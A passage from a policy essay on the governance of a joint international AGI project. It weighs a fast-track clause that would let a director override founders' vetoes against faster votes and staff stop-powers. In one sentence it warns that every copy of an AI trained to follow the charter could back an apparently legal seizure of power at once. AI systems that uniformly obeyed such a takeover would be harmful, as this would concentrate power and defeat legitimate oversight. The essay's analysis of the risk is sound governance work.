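A joint AGI project could get most of the benefits of a fast-track clause by making ordinary votes faster and giving staff a permanent power to stop dangerous work. The clause would then be needed mainly for speeding up or deploying AI over a founder's objection. Those decisions are the hardest to undo and most need broad consent. In the break-even example, cutting the avoidable loss from 10 to 2 was enough to make the clause not worth having.

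A fast-track clause could also make a seizure of power look legal. The director could point to a signed declaration, and engineers might obey for the same reason that German officials obeyed the Enabling Act. Every copy of an AI trained to follow the charter could make the same mistake at once.

The case for leaving out a fast-track clause is weaker if a member might deliberately block action. A founder could hold out for money, or a rival could pressure its government. The US might then use the datacentres on its own soil without permission, with no time limit, no list of forbidden measures and no duty to open its logs. The choice depends partly on why the founders expect votes to fail. If they mainly expect slow procedure, they can fix the procedure and leave the vetoes alone. If they expect deliberate refusal, they have to decide whether they fear misuse of a limited exception more than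 an open breach of the charter.
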